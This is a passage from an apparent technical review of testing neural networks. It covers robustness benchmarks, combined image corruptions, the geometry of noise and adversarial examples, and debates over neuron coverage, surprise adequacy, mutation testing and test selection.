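where pᵢ is the share of the answers that name class i. If all the answers agree, S = 1, and S falls as the answers spread over more classes. It is 0.36 for the unstable bird. The detector flags an image as weak when S is below a threshold, which Tian set using images with known labels.

Tian scored the detectors with F1 = 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of flagged images that are weak and recall R is the share of weak images that the detector flags.

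| Detector and task | Best F1, cutoff 0.75 | Average | Best F1, cutoff 0.50 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box, image classifiers | 91.4% | 76.9% | 79.1% | 61.1% |
| Black-box, image classifiers | 99.1% | 96.5% | 85.7% | 72.9% |
| White-box, driving networks | 78.9% | 58.2% | 68.2% | 47.9% |

The detectors scored best where weak points were common and therefore easier to find. The white-box detector reached an F1 of 91.4% on clothing images, about 63% of which were weak for that network. It flagged 6,907 of the 10,000 test images, and 6,034 of those were weak. Flagging 6,907 images at random would have given an F1 of 65.7%. Tian also tried flagging images on which the network had low confidence. This method flagged 439 images, 428 of which were weak, but its F1 was 12.4% because it missed thousands of weak images that the network labelled confidently.

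Like other consistency checks, the black-box detector misses an image that the network mislabels the same way every time. It can also misjudge an image when the network gives its neighbors different labels. If a network labels 70% of an image's neighbors "bird" and 30% "airplane", S is 0.58 whether the image shows a bird or an airplane. The image is weak at the 0.75 cutoff in both cases, but at the 0.50 cutoff it is weak only if it shows an airplane. This ambiguity probably explains part of the drop in the average score from 96.5% to 72.9%.

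For the driving networks, Tian added artificial rain or fog to simulator frames and judged the steering angles by DeepTest's rule, with λ = 3. The detector's 78.9% was on the network Epoch, where about 59% of the frames were weak and random flagging would have scored 58.6%. It scored 54.1% on the network DAVE-2 and 41.7% on Chauffeur, and about half of the frames it flagged for Chauffeur were not weak. Tian didn't use the black-box detector here. A moving car has little time to try variants of each frame, and two predicted angles are almost never identical, so S would be uninformative.

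### ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A

Researchers have long used two standard image collections to compare networks on errors of this kind. Hendrycks and Dietterich created ImageNet-C in 2018 by applying 15 kinds of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression, to ImageNet photographs at five levels of severity. ImageNet-A, from 2021, where the "A" stands for "adversarial", consists of unaltered photographs that Hendrycks and colleagues chose because they were difficult for networks. Because of this selection, accuracy on ImageNet-A doesn't estimate how often a network errs on ordinary photographs.

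Networks have improved greatly on both. The following scores come from *DINOv2* (2023) and *DINOv3* (2025), which each introduced a network of the same name and compared it with others. For every network, the researchers trained only a simple final classifier on ImageNet and left the rest unchanged.

| Network | Reported in | Accuracy on ImageNet-A | Error score on ImageNet-C (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
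| MAE | 2023 | 10.2% | 61.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 2023 | 63.8% | 45.3 |
| DINOv2 (largest version) | 2025 | 81.7% | 24.1 |
| PEcore | 2025 | 89.0% | 22.7 |
| DINOv3 | 2025 | 86.9% | 19.6 |

PEcore scored 89.0% on ImageNet-A, close to its 89.3% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The 2025 tests used larger versions of the images than the 2023 tests did, which may explain some of the rise.

Smaller and older networks still do much worse. *Accessing Vision Foundation Models via ImageNet-1K* (2024) lists scores for a small and a large version of DINOv2. The two differ by only five points on ordinary ImageNet photographs (81.2% against 86.3%), but on ImageNet-A the small version scores 34.1% and the large one 71.4%. Their error scores on ImageNet-C are 54.3 and 31.4, respectively. A developer who needs a small network to save computing power therefore can't assume it will match the best published scores.

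Another approach is to adjust a network, without labels, to the images it receives in use. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) reports that this reduced one network's average error on ImageNet-C from 55.8% to 39.4%. The gain was much smaller in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), where the proposed method raised CLIP's average accuracy on the corrupted images from 25.7% to 26.3%. CLIP is an older network that relates images to text. Its accuracy ranged from 13.0% under one kind of noise to 55.0% under changed brightness.

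A better score on ImageNet-C doesn't guarantee fewer errors under other variations. *ImageNet-D* (2024) tested networks trained on altered images on new pictures of objects made with an image generator. These networks had lower error than the baseline on ImageNet-C, but were no better on the new pictures and in some cases worse. Pretraining on a large dataset did help. *Lost in Translation* (2024) found that modern networks still make errors after small, realistic changes, such as shifting a photograph by a few pixels.

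The way an image is saved can change how a network classifies it. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) tested an InceptionV3 network on the strongest level of random noise in ImageNet-C. The network was 57% accurate when they added the noise themselves, but 10% accurate on the published files, which have the same type of noise but are also JPEG-compressed. People can hardly see the difference, yet the network labelled one image "space shuttle" with 99% confidence before compression and "submarine" with 52% confidence afterwards.

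### Several variations at once

ImageNet-C applies one corruption at a time, but a car's camera may shake in fog. Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026), in *TESTIFAI*, give the example of a lane detector that works in fog or motion blur alone but fails when both are present. They offer this as an illustration and didn't measure it. Their tool, TestifAI, measures and predicts a network's accuracy under combinations of variations.

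A tester chooses several variations and gives each a severity from 0 (no change) to 5. Three variations produce 6³ = 216 combinations:

- one with no change;
- 15 with a single variation;
- 75 with two variations;
- 125 with all three.

Arif and colleagues tested every combination of variations on five tasks: recognizing handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 pictures, traffic signs and objects in driving scenes, and judging whether two questions mean the same thing. For the questions, the variations were synonyms, typing mistakes, contractions and punctuation. With more simultaneous variations, accuracy tended to fall further and to differ more between combinations.

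Accuracy can be lower under a combination of variations even if the combination causes no new errors. Suppose a network is 90% accurate under blur and 80% accurate under fog. If no image fails under both, and every image that fails under one also fails under the combination, accuracy will fall to 70% even if the combination causes no other failures. Only accuracy below 70% would prove that some images fail only under the combination. Arif and colleagues expect an accuracy of 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% if the variations act independently, which is also possible without new errors.

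Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2021) provide more direct evidence. They tested driving networks on pairs of image changes. According to *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, 2026), their study showed that combinations can expose errors that testers miss when they try each change alone.

The number of combinations grows quickly, so TestifAI runs only the 91 with at most two variations. It trains a random forest, which is a collection of decision trees, on those 91 to predict the rest. Multiplying the accuracies for single variations would be simpler, but it would count errors on unaltered inputs more than once. For example, the object detector that Arif and colleagues tested was 82.2% accurate on unaltered driving scenes. If two changes had no effect at all, accuracy would stay at 82.2%, but multiplication would predict 0.822² = 67.6%.

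Over 90% of the method's accuracy estimates for the 216 combinations were within ten percentage points of the measured value, including those for the 91 combinations it was trained on. For the most severe conditions, all of them triples it was not trained on, the average error was at most 10.9 points. At least for these tasks, accuracy under three variations is therefore largely predictable from accuracy under one and two. Arif and colleagues warn that the method can go wrong when three variations interact in a way that no pair reveals.

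Some combinations of variations make an image unrecognizable to people and therefore invalid as a test. The number of variations is a poor predictor of which combinations do this. Arif and colleagues compared two altered versions of one picture, both with the same total severity. The version with four variations was closer to ordinary images than the version with three, according to a statistical measure of realism. The measure isn't reliable for every picture, since some recognizable and unrecognizable images got equal scores.

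TestNav, a second tool from the same group, searches for combinations of variations that cause many errors while keeping the input close to the original. To check it, Arif and colleagues measured all 1,296 combinations of four variations on each of four benchmarks: small photographs, question pairs and two sets of programming tasks. They kept a combination unless another caused at least as many errors and stayed at least as close to the original, and did better on one of the two. The remaining combinations contained between one and four variations. Testing only one variation at a time will therefore miss some of the most damaging realistic conditions.

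### Random noise and the nearest error

Ordinary noise changes an image at random, whereas an attacker looks for the smallest change that produces an error. Ford and colleagues worked out how the two are related. Let x₀ be an image that the network labels correctly, with n pixel values between 0 and 1. Gaussian noise adds to each value an independent random amount from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and z denotes the list of these amounts.

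Now assume that the errors fill a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary at distance d from x₀. Let w be a list of n numbers, with length 1, that gives the direction from x₀ straight to the boundary. The derivation then takes three steps:

1. The noisy image is an error when the noise carries it at least a distance d in direction w, that is, when w·z ≥ d.
2. Because w has length 1, w·z is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has.
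3. The error rate is therefore μ = Φ(−d/σ), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t.

Solving for the distance gives

d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

Suppose noise with σ = 0.1 causes an error 1% of the time. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.326, the nearest error lies at a distance of about 0.23. The typical length of the noise is σ√n. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has n = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so this length is 0.1 × 388, or about 39, which is almost 170 times the distance to the nearest error. For the 32 × 32 images that Ford and colleagues use as their example, the noise has a length of 5.54, about 24 times the distance to the nearest error.

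The difference arises because random noise spreads over 150,528 dimensions, and only its component in direction w moves the image closer to the boundary. An attacker can put the whole change into that direction. A change of length 0.23, spread evenly over the image, alters each pixel value by about 0.0006, less than one step on the usual brightness scale from 0 to 255.

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, had already proposed that geometry of this kind explains why very accurate networks are vulnerable to tiny changes. On this account, adversarial examples need no special explanation, because a network that sometimes errs in ordinary noise must also have errors very close to the original image. Reducing the random error rate moves these errors away only slowly. For noise with σ = 0.1, lowering the rate from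 1% to one in a million roughly doubles the distance, from 0.23 to 0.48.

An adversarial example alone doesn't show how often errors occur without an attacker. If the nearest error is at distance 0.233 from the input, noise causes an error about 12% of the time with σ = 0.2 and 1% of the time with σ = 0.1. With σ = 0.05, the rate is under two in a million, although an attacker could still use the same nearby error.

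Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error they could find. Most results lay close to the prediction, but individual images can depart from it. For one photograph of a panda, the formula predicted that the nearest image labelled "miniature poodle" would be 0.246 away, and the search found one at 0.189. Another search found an error with a different label, "indri", at only 0.024.

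The half-space is an assumption, and error regions of other shapes give different answers. If every image within a distance of 39 from x₀ were classified correctly and every image beyond it were misclassified, noise with σ = 0.1 would still cause occasional errors, but an attacker would have to change the original by 39 to reach one. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a weaker result that holds for any shape. If noise causes errors at a rate μ below one half, then at least half of the *noisy* images lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In the example, the noisy images are close to errors although the original is not.

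A real network for handwritten digits, trained on adversarial examples, also breaks the pattern. It withstood small deliberate changes better than an ordinarily trained network did, but in Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 its accuracy was only 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for the ordinary network. Under "pepper" noise, which sets randomly chosen pixels to one extreme value, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4%. Earlier researchers had observed that this network seems to apply a threshold to each pixel, which removes small changes, and Ford and colleagues conclude that it violates the assumption of a roughly flat boundary.

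The formula doesn't give error rates for most natural variations, because they aren't Gaussian noise. Fog, rotation and lower contrast, for example, change many pixels together. On CIFAR-10, training on adversarial examples raised average accuracy across the corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%, but accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% under the most severe change in contrast and from 76.6% to 44.2% in the thickest fog. Testing the network only against attacks and random noise would have missed both losses.

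## Test adequacy on single inputs: coverage criteria and the evidence

A network may pass its tests because it is good or because the tests were too easy. A test set is adequate if it is thorough enough for people to rely on its result. Accuracy alone can't show whether a test set is adequate. A network that fails in fog may still score 99% on a thousand daylight photographs, because none of them shows fog.

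Most work on test adequacy for neural networks starts from instance-wise errors, where each test is a single input that receives one verdict from the oracle. A test set is adequate if it would expose the inputs that the network gets wrong. Nobody knows in advance which inputs those are, and labels cost money, so researchers have looked for a quantity that testers can calculate before labelling anything and that rises with the tests' chance of exposing an error.

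Testers of ordinary programs measure code coverage, such as the share of a program's statements that the tests run, because a statement that no test has run may hide a bug. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) cites the standard ECSS-E-ST-40C, which requires 100% statement coverage for software at two critical levels. Code coverage is of little use for testing a neural network, because the computer runs the same multiplications and additions on every input. Testing a network on one picture of a bird covers essentially the same code as testing it on 10,000 varied pictures. Only the numbers passing through the network differ, so coverage criteria for networks use the outputs of neurons.

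### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage in 2017 with DeepXplore. Let N be the network's neurons and T the test inputs. Let out(n, x) be the output of neuron n on input x, after scaling each layer so that its smallest output becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. With a threshold t, neuron coverage is

NC_t(T) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|.

Here is an invented layer of five neurons with two test pictures:

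| Picture | n₁ | n₂ | n₃ | n₄ | n₅ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

With t = 0.5, picture A activates n₁ and n₄, and picture B activates n₂ and n₄. Together they activate three of the five neurons, so coverage is 60%. To raise coverage, a tester would look for a picture that activates n₃ or n₅.

A neuron counts as covered if at least one test input activates it. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, print the condition as "for all x". Read literally, that would mean only n₄ is covered in the example, and adding a test could lower coverage.

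Coverage depends heavily on the threshold t. In the example, it is 80% with t = 0.2 and 40% with t = 0.75, for the same pictures and network. Harel-Canada and colleagues measured the same effect in eight real networks. On average, the unaltered test images activated 85.6% of the neurons with t = 0, 22.8% with t = 0.2, 4.8% with t = 0.5 and 1.2% with t = 0.75. A coverage figure cannot be interpreted without its threshold, and there is no agreed way to choose one.

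### Finer criteria

Neuron coverage treats an output just above the threshold the same as one far above it. Ma and colleagues proposed finer criteria, called DeepGauge. They run the training data through the network and record each neuron's lowest and highest output, low_n and high_n. They call the range between these values the neuron's major function region and everything outside it the corner-case region, and errors can occur in both.

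To measure how well the tests explore the major function region, they divide each neuron's range into k equal sections. The k-multisection neuron coverage is

KMNC(T, k) = Σₙ (number of sections of n's range that some test reaches) / (k · |N|).

Suppose a neuron's training outputs run from 0 to 10 and k = 5, so that each section is 2 wide. Four tests give outputs of 1, 1.5, 7 and 12. The first two fall in the same section and the third in another, so the tests cover two of five sections, or 40%. The output of 12 is outside the range and adds nothing to this score, but it does count under some of the other criteria:

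- *Neuron boundary coverage* counts outputs outside the training range, on either side.
- *Strong neuron activation coverage* counts only neurons whose output exceeds the top of the range.
- *Top-k neuron coverage* counts neurons that rank among the k most active in their layer on at least one test.
- *Top-k neuron patterns* counts the different combinations of such neurons.

Ma and colleagues found that existing test sets mostly exercise the major function region and contain few corner cases. They also compared ordinary test data with adversarial examples from four kinds of attack, and concluded that higher coverage potentially indicates a better chance of finding defects. A rise in coverage is not enough to support that conclusion, because adding inputs of any kind can never lower coverage under criteria like these. To support it, adversarial examples would have to raise coverage more than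 the same number of ordinary images would.

### Surprise adequacy

Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) objected in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy* that all these criteria count neurons and therefore reveal little about any single input. One image can reach at most one section of each neuron's range, so its k-multisection coverage is 1/k, or less if some neurons' outputs fall outside their ranges. The score doesn't show how far outside they fall.

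They proposed measuring how much an input differs from the training data, as the network processes it. The outputs of all the chosen neurons on input x form a list α(x), called its activation trace. There are two ways to compare this trace with the traces of the n training inputs. Likelihood-based surprise estimates how densely the training traces lie around α(x):

f̂(x) = (1/n) Σ K(α(x) − α(xᵢ)),
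LSA(x) = −log f̂(x).

K is a smooth function that peaks at zero, so each training trace near α(x) raises the density. A rare trace has a low density and so a high surprise. With natural logarithms, a density of 0.01 gives a surprise of 4.6, and a density of 0.0001 gives 9.2.

Distance-based surprise is for classifiers. It takes the class that the network predicts for x and proceeds in three steps:

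1. Find the nearest training trace in the predicted class, and call its distance from α(x) a.
2. From that training trace, find the nearest training trace in any other class, and call this distance b.
3. Calculate DSA(x) = a / b.

If a = 2 and b = 5, the surprise is 0.4. If a = 6 and b = 5, it is 1.2, and the input is further from its predicted class than that class is from its neighbor. The calculation is convenient because it needs no label for x, but for the same reason it can miss errors. If a bird's trace lies deep among those of airplanes and the network answers "airplane", the surprise is low and the error looks like a routine case.

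To score a whole test set, Kim, Feldt and Yoo divide the range of surprise values from 0 to an upper limit U into equal buckets and calculate the share of buckets that contain at least one input. With U = 2 and four buckets, three inputs with surprises of 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2 fill two buckets, so the surprise coverage is 50%. The limit is necessary because an input can be arbitrarily surprising but irrelevant to the network's task, such as a traffic sign given to a network that classifies animals.

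A detector that used only surprise values could separate adversarial examples from ordinary images. It scored up to 100% on handwritten digits and up to 94.5% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. Deliberately altered inputs therefore produce unusual surprise values, but this doesn't establish that an unaltered photograph of a bird in poor light does too.

### Does higher coverage expose more errors?

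Coverage testing depends on the testable premise that sets with higher coverage should expose more errors. Earlier work, including a 2019 contribution by Li and colleagues, gave preliminary evidence that such structural criteria could be misleading. Harel-Canada and colleagues cite this work and then report a larger experiment they ran.

They started from sets of 100 images with every class equally represented, and altered the images with one of two standard attacks, Carlini-Wagner (CW) or projected gradient descent (PGD). Such attacks barely change neuron coverage, so they added a term that rewards an even spread of activity within each layer and makes idle neurons fire. With the CW attack, the search looks for the change δ that minimizes

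c · L(x + δ) + ‖δ‖ + w Σ_l D(out_l(x + δ), U).

The loss L is low when the network is wrong, ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and D measures how far the activity in layer l is from a uniform distribution U. The constant c balances the loss against the size of the change, and the weight w sets how much coverage counts in the search. They produced 2,095 test sets with over 200,000 images by varying w, the target layer and the attack settings. They used eight networks: four for handwritten digits, two for CIFAR-10 and two for steering a car.

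Eight networks, two attacks and four thresholds give 64 correlations between neuron coverage and the share of images that the network got wrong. Harel-Canada and colleagues called a correlation strong if it was at least 0.7. Only two of the 64 were strong and positive, both for the same digit network, and 33 were negative. They also examined two other properties that a test set should have:

| Property | Strong positive support | Negative results |
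|---|---|---|
| More errors found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
| More natural images | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| More even spread of predicted classes | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

The researchers judged naturalness with two automatic measures, one comparing generated images with real ones and the other measuring how recognizable the generated images are. They excluded the digit images because these measures are unsuitable for them. Searching for higher coverage made the predictions less evenly spread across classes, because some classes activate more neurons than others and the search favors those classes.

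Part of the negative result comes from the experiment's design, because an attack that must also spread activity is less able to make the network wrong. On average, the attacks succeeded on 65% of images when w was 0, but on only 35% when w was 100,000. The experiment is good evidence against using neuron coverage as a target when generating tests. It is weaker evidence against using coverage to compare two collections of photographs gathered in the ordinary way. Harel-Canada and colleagues draw roughly the same distinction. They report a lack of correlation but don't claim that neuron coverage is useless, and they warn mainly against making it the objective. They also point out that researchers have raised similar doubts about code coverage in ordinary programs.

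All the errors in this experiment came from attacks. For errors without an attacker, *TEASMA* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and colleagues, 2023) cites three studies that found no significant link between a test set's neuron or layer coverage and how many errors or faults it exposed. This is more direct evidence against the premise, though the mispredicted inputs in such studies may include altered ones.

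### A criterion for whole layers

Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, accepted that the existing criteria work badly and blamed the way they treat neurons. A statement in a program can go unused, but a neuron below the threshold still affects the network's answer. Neurons in a layer also work together, so what matters is how their outputs vary jointly. From this they derived eight requirements for a criterion. It should

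- use the exact outputs of neurons rather than categories such as "activated";
- take account of correlations between neurons;
- reflect how a layer's outputs are distributed;
- respond to dense and sparse regions of that distribution;
- be able to use what the training data reveal;
- run efficiently on modern hardware;
- be cheap to update when a new test arrives;
- have no settings that the tester must choose.

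Their own criterion, NLC (for "NeuraL Coverage"), meets all eight. It calculates the covariance between every pair of neurons in a layer, which is large when the two outputs vary strongly together. For a layer l with m_l neurons, it averages the absolute values, and then it adds up the layers:

NLC = Σ_l (1/m_l²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov_l(i, j)|.

A neuron's covariance with itself is its variance. Two neurons that each have a variance of 4 and a covariance of 1 with each other give (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5.

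To compare criteria, Yuan and colleagues built test sets whose order they thought obvious. A set of 10,000 real images should score higher than one made from 100 images by adding random noise many times over. Adversarial examples, nearly all of which the network gets wrong, should score higher than ordinary test images. The following results are for one ResNet on CIFAR-10 and give the increase over the coverage that the training data had already reached:

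| Test set | Neuron coverage (t = 0.75) | NLC |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary test images | 2.15% | 1.03 |
| 10,000 noisy versions of 100 images | 2.52% | 0.05 |
| 100,000 noisy versions of 100 images | 4.54% | 0.47 |
| Adversarial examples (CW) | 0.90% | 2.4 |
| Adversarial examples (PGD) | 1.43% | 22.9 |

Neuron coverage is highest for the largest set, even though that set consists of near-copies, and it is lower for adversarial examples than for ordinary images. NLC gives the expected order in every comparison.

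They also used the criteria to guide fuzzing, a method from ordinary software testing that alters inputs repeatedly and keeps those that raise coverage. This experiment is closer to errors without an attacker, since the alterations included brightness, contrast, rotation and blur. Each run started from 1,000 test images and stopped after 10,000 rounds or six hours. The table gives the number of errors among the images that each run kept:

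| Guide | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 4,730 of 10,000 | 6,448 of 10,000 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,063 of 1,817 | 3,309 of 4,157 |
| k-multisection coverage | 0 of 0 | 0 of 0 |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 8 of 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 743 of 889 | 24 of 31 |
| NLC | 8,716 of 10,000 | 9,975 of 10,000 |

Guiding changes by neuron coverage produced far fewer errors than making them at random. Small random alterations rarely push an idle neuron over the threshold, so the guided run discards most of the alterations it tries. The surprise criterion took so long to compute that its run had time for only a few alterations, which limited its results.

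NLC clearly beat random changes here, but the comparison has two weaknesses. The random run skipped the check that an altered image was still valid, so the conditions weren't equal. The check was also mechanical and accepted an image if fewer than 20% of its pixels changed or if no pixel changed by more than 40% of the brightness scale. An image can pass this check and no longer show its original object, so some of the 8,716 errors may be false alarms like those human reviewers found in other generated tests.

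### Objections to the layer-wise criterion

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a group whose first author also devised surprise adequacy, deny that NLC is a coverage criterion at all. Adding a test to a set shouldn't reduce its coverage, because the earlier tests still cover what they covered before. NLC can fall. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Two more tests with outputs of +5 and −5 bring it down to

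(100 + 100 + 25 + 25)/4 = 62.5,

even if the new tests expose errors that the old ones missed.

Yuan and colleagues had noticed that adding a test can lower NLC, so they ignored any test that would do so. Under this rule, NLC depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, NLC rises to 25, and adding +10 and −10 takes it to 62.5. In the opposite order, NLC reaches 100 and the rule excludes the other two tests. To measure this effect in practice, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues shuffled real test sets 20 times for three networks. The lowest value was up to 4.22% below the highest on CIFAR-10 and up to 10.42% below it on ImageNet.

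NLC also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide when to stop. Yuan and colleagues report that the same CIFAR-10 test images raised it by 0.61 for one network and 403.95 for another. They answer that developers should push the value as high as they can. That may suit a program that generates tests, but not a developer who has to decide whether a finished test set is good enough. Neuron coverage has a maximum of 100%, but it can get there too soon. Yuan and colleagues mention a case in which the CIFAR-10 training images alone activated every neuron of a ResNet with t = 0.2.

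Two further objections concern the formula. The last layer supplied over 89% of NLC in every case that Kim, Humbatova and colleagues examined, so the sum over layers tells a tester almost nothing about the others. Adding up absolute covariances also discards their pattern. For three neurons, these two covariance matrices have the same sum, 16:

| | First matrix | Second matrix |
|---|---|---|
| n₁ | 4, 1, 0 | 4, 0, 2 |
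| n₂ | 1, 4, 1 | 0, 4, 0 |
| n₃ | 0, 1, 4 | 2, 0, 4 |

In the first case, n₂ varies with both n₁ and n₃, while in the second, n₁ and n₃ vary together and n₂ is independent. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues suggest using the determinant instead, which measures the volume the outputs fill and is 56 in the first case and 48 in the second. They concede that this would take more computation and wouldn't solve the other problems.

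Their most general objection is to the test sets whose order was assumed to be "obvious". Coverage and the ability to expose errors are different properties. A set made up entirely of adversarial examples exposes many errors but may leave most ordinary inputs untried, so there is no reason to expect its coverage to be higher. Yuan and colleagues had also assumed that adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answer make for poor tests. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues tried such images on 101 deliberately faulty versions of a network. The ordinary test set detected 44 of the faulty versions and the perturbed set detected 46. The difference is small, but under the assumed order the ordinary set should have detected more.

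They do not dispute the design of the fuzzing experiment, which remains the best evidence for NLC. The experiment supports using NLC to guide a search for errors, but it does not establish whether a high NLC value shows that a test set is adequate.

Kim, Humbatova and colleagues also observe that studies of coverage have mostly used adversarial examples and rarely examined other mispredicted inputs. They recommend testing coverage criteria on a wide range of faults, ideally real ones that developers have encountered. No comprehensive collection of real faults exists, so they propose using faults that researchers insert on purpose.

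### Damaging the network on purpose

Mutation testing inserts faults to check whether tests detect them. In an ordinary program, a tester might change a plus sign to a minus sign in a copy of the code and run the tests again. If they all still pass, they don't detect that mistake. The changed copy is called a mutant, and a test that detects the change "kills" it.

There are two ways to make a mutant of a network. A pre-training mutant is a new network trained after altering the training data or the training program, for example by removing some examples. A post-training mutant is made by altering a finished network, for example by changing some of its weights or switching off a layer. Pre-training mutants resemble developers' real mistakes more closely but take far longer to make. When Abbasishahkoo and colleagues compared two tools on a small digit-recognition network, the post-training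 tool finished in under 49 minutes and the pre-training tool took more than 123 hours.

If a mutant is so badly damaged that almost any input reveals the damage, killing it is no evidence that the tests are good. The post-training tool DeepMutation++ therefore discards mutants whose accuracy is below 90% of the original network's, and also those killed by more than 20% of the inputs.

A test set kills a mutant if it contains at least one input that the original network gets right and the mutant gets wrong. The standard mutation score is

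MS = (number of mutants killed) / (number of mutants).

One instance-wise error is thus enough to kill a mutant, which makes a high score easy to reach. Abbasishahkoo and colleagues illustrate this with four images of handwritten digits (3, 5, 3 and 7), all of which the original network labels correctly. One mutant mislabels the first two, and another mislabels all four. Both count as killed, so the standard score is 1.

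Other researchers count classes as well. The first mutant fails on two digits (3 and 5) and the second on three (3, 5 and 7). With two mutants and ten possible digits, the score is (2 + 3)/(2 × 10) = 0.25. A third version averages the share of mutants that each picture kills, which gives (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75. The same four pictures can therefore get a perfect score or a very poor one, depending on the version used.

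TEASMA, the method of Abbasishahkoo and colleagues, uses a test set's adequacy score to predict its fault detection rate, the share of a network's faults that the set will detect. Several errors may count as one fault. An engineer first uses the network's training set to work out how the score relates to the detection rate for that network. The engineer then calculates the score of a new, unlabelled test set, predicts its detection rate with a margin of error, and decides whether the set is worth labelling.

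Abbasishahkoo and colleagues tried this on seven network designs and six image datasets, with four different scores. The scores were closely related to the detection rate, but the relation was usually far from a straight line and varied greatly between networks. A mutation score of 0.8 might go with a high detection rate for one network and a mediocre one for another. Once they had fitted a separate model to each network, the predictions were much better:

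| Score used for the prediction | Lowest R² | Average error of the predicted rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation score | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Distance-based surprise coverage | 0.90 | 0.17 |
| Input distribution coverage | 0.90 | 0.18 |

R² is the share of the variation in actual detection rates that the predictions explain, and the error is a root mean square. Input distribution coverage uses only the inputs. It compresses them with a separate network and checks which combinations of features occur. Likelihood-based surprise coverage, the fourth score, was not useful for prediction.

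A detection rate of 70% predicted from the mutation score would typically be off by about nine percentage points. That is accurate enough to tell a weak test set from a strong one, and it is the best result for any adequacy measure described here. It also means that post-training mutants are useful although they are artificial. But the relation between score and detection rate comes from the training set, and Abbasishahkoo and colleagues claim only that high accuracy on an adequate test set predicts good performance on new inputs *from the same distribution*. If the training data contain no foggy roads, the method cannot reveal that the tests lack them too.

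### What researchers now use coverage for

Coverage criteria have remained popular despite the evidence against them. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) reviews 89 papers on the subject published since 2017. It describes the link between coverage and errors as an underlying assumption of the field, and lists the relation between structural coverage and the aims of testing as an open problem. It also calls for standard evaluation methods, because the networks, datasets and measures vary from paper to paper.

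Recent work suggests that the choice of criterion may affect computing time more than it affects finding errors. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) compared seven criteria as guides for fuzzing on four image datasets, with changes such as fog, rain, blur and altered brightness. Runs took about 128 minutes on average with the fastest criterion, which uses the network's compressed representation of each image, and more than two days with k-multisection coverage. The criteria differed only modestly in the coverage they reached and in how much the resulting images helped when added to the training data.

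Retraining raised accuracy on generated images that the network hadn't seen by 77.5 percentage points on average, and lowered accuracy on the original test images by 0.37 points. The program kept only images that the original network misclassified, so accuracy on them started at or near zero, which makes the gain less surprising. Comparing the criteria with one another also can't show how much any of them adds beyond random changes.

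A fuzzing program chooses which image to alter next, and Vekariya and colleagues found that some programs keep choosing the same few, another problem that a count of errors would not reveal. With the selection method of an older tool, TensorFuzz, only 7% of the starting images ever led to an error. DeepHunter's method raised this to 65%, and a new method that spreads the effort more evenly raised it to 78%.

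In many projects, the tester has plenty of images but lacks the money to label them all. Test selection means choosing which ones to label. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three goals: finding errors and the faults behind them, estimating the network's accuracy, and choosing examples for retraining.

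The aims of finding errors and estimating accuracy can conflict. Suppose a network gets 300 of 10,000 unlabelled inputs wrong, and the tester can label only 100. To find errors, the tester would ideally pick 100 inputs that the network gets wrong, but treating them as a representative sample would put the accuracy at 0%. To estimate accuracy, the tester would ideally pick three inputs that the network gets wrong and 97 that it gets right, which gives the correct figure of 97% but exposes only three errors.

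Zhang and colleagues compared 15 methods of selecting inputs to find errors, estimate accuracy or retrain the network, using 13 networks that handled images, text or Android apps. Some methods choose the inputs on which the network is least certain, some choose inputs unlike its training data, and others, including neuron coverage and k-multisection coverage, aim for variety. The study covered 1,640 combinations of method, purpose and data. Methods that aim for variety estimated accuracy better than methods designed to do so, and other methods also outperformed those designed for retraining. The best methods for finding errors were slow, but the other two purposes involved no trade-off between effectiveness and speed.

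The data included five kinds of shift, meaning differences between the test inputs and the network's training data. One kind was adversarial, and the other four (corruption, change over time, natural differences and changes in how common each class is) need no attacker. Of 26 earlier papers that Zhang and colleagues surveyed, 11 had used adversarial inputs and eight had used corrupted ones, but only two had looked at natural shifts and none at changes in class frequency. In the new study, the methods' performance didn't clearly differ between kinds of shift. This gives some reason to expect that a selection method that works on adversarial inputs will also work on inputs that nobody has tampered with.

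## From a count of errors to a failure rate in use

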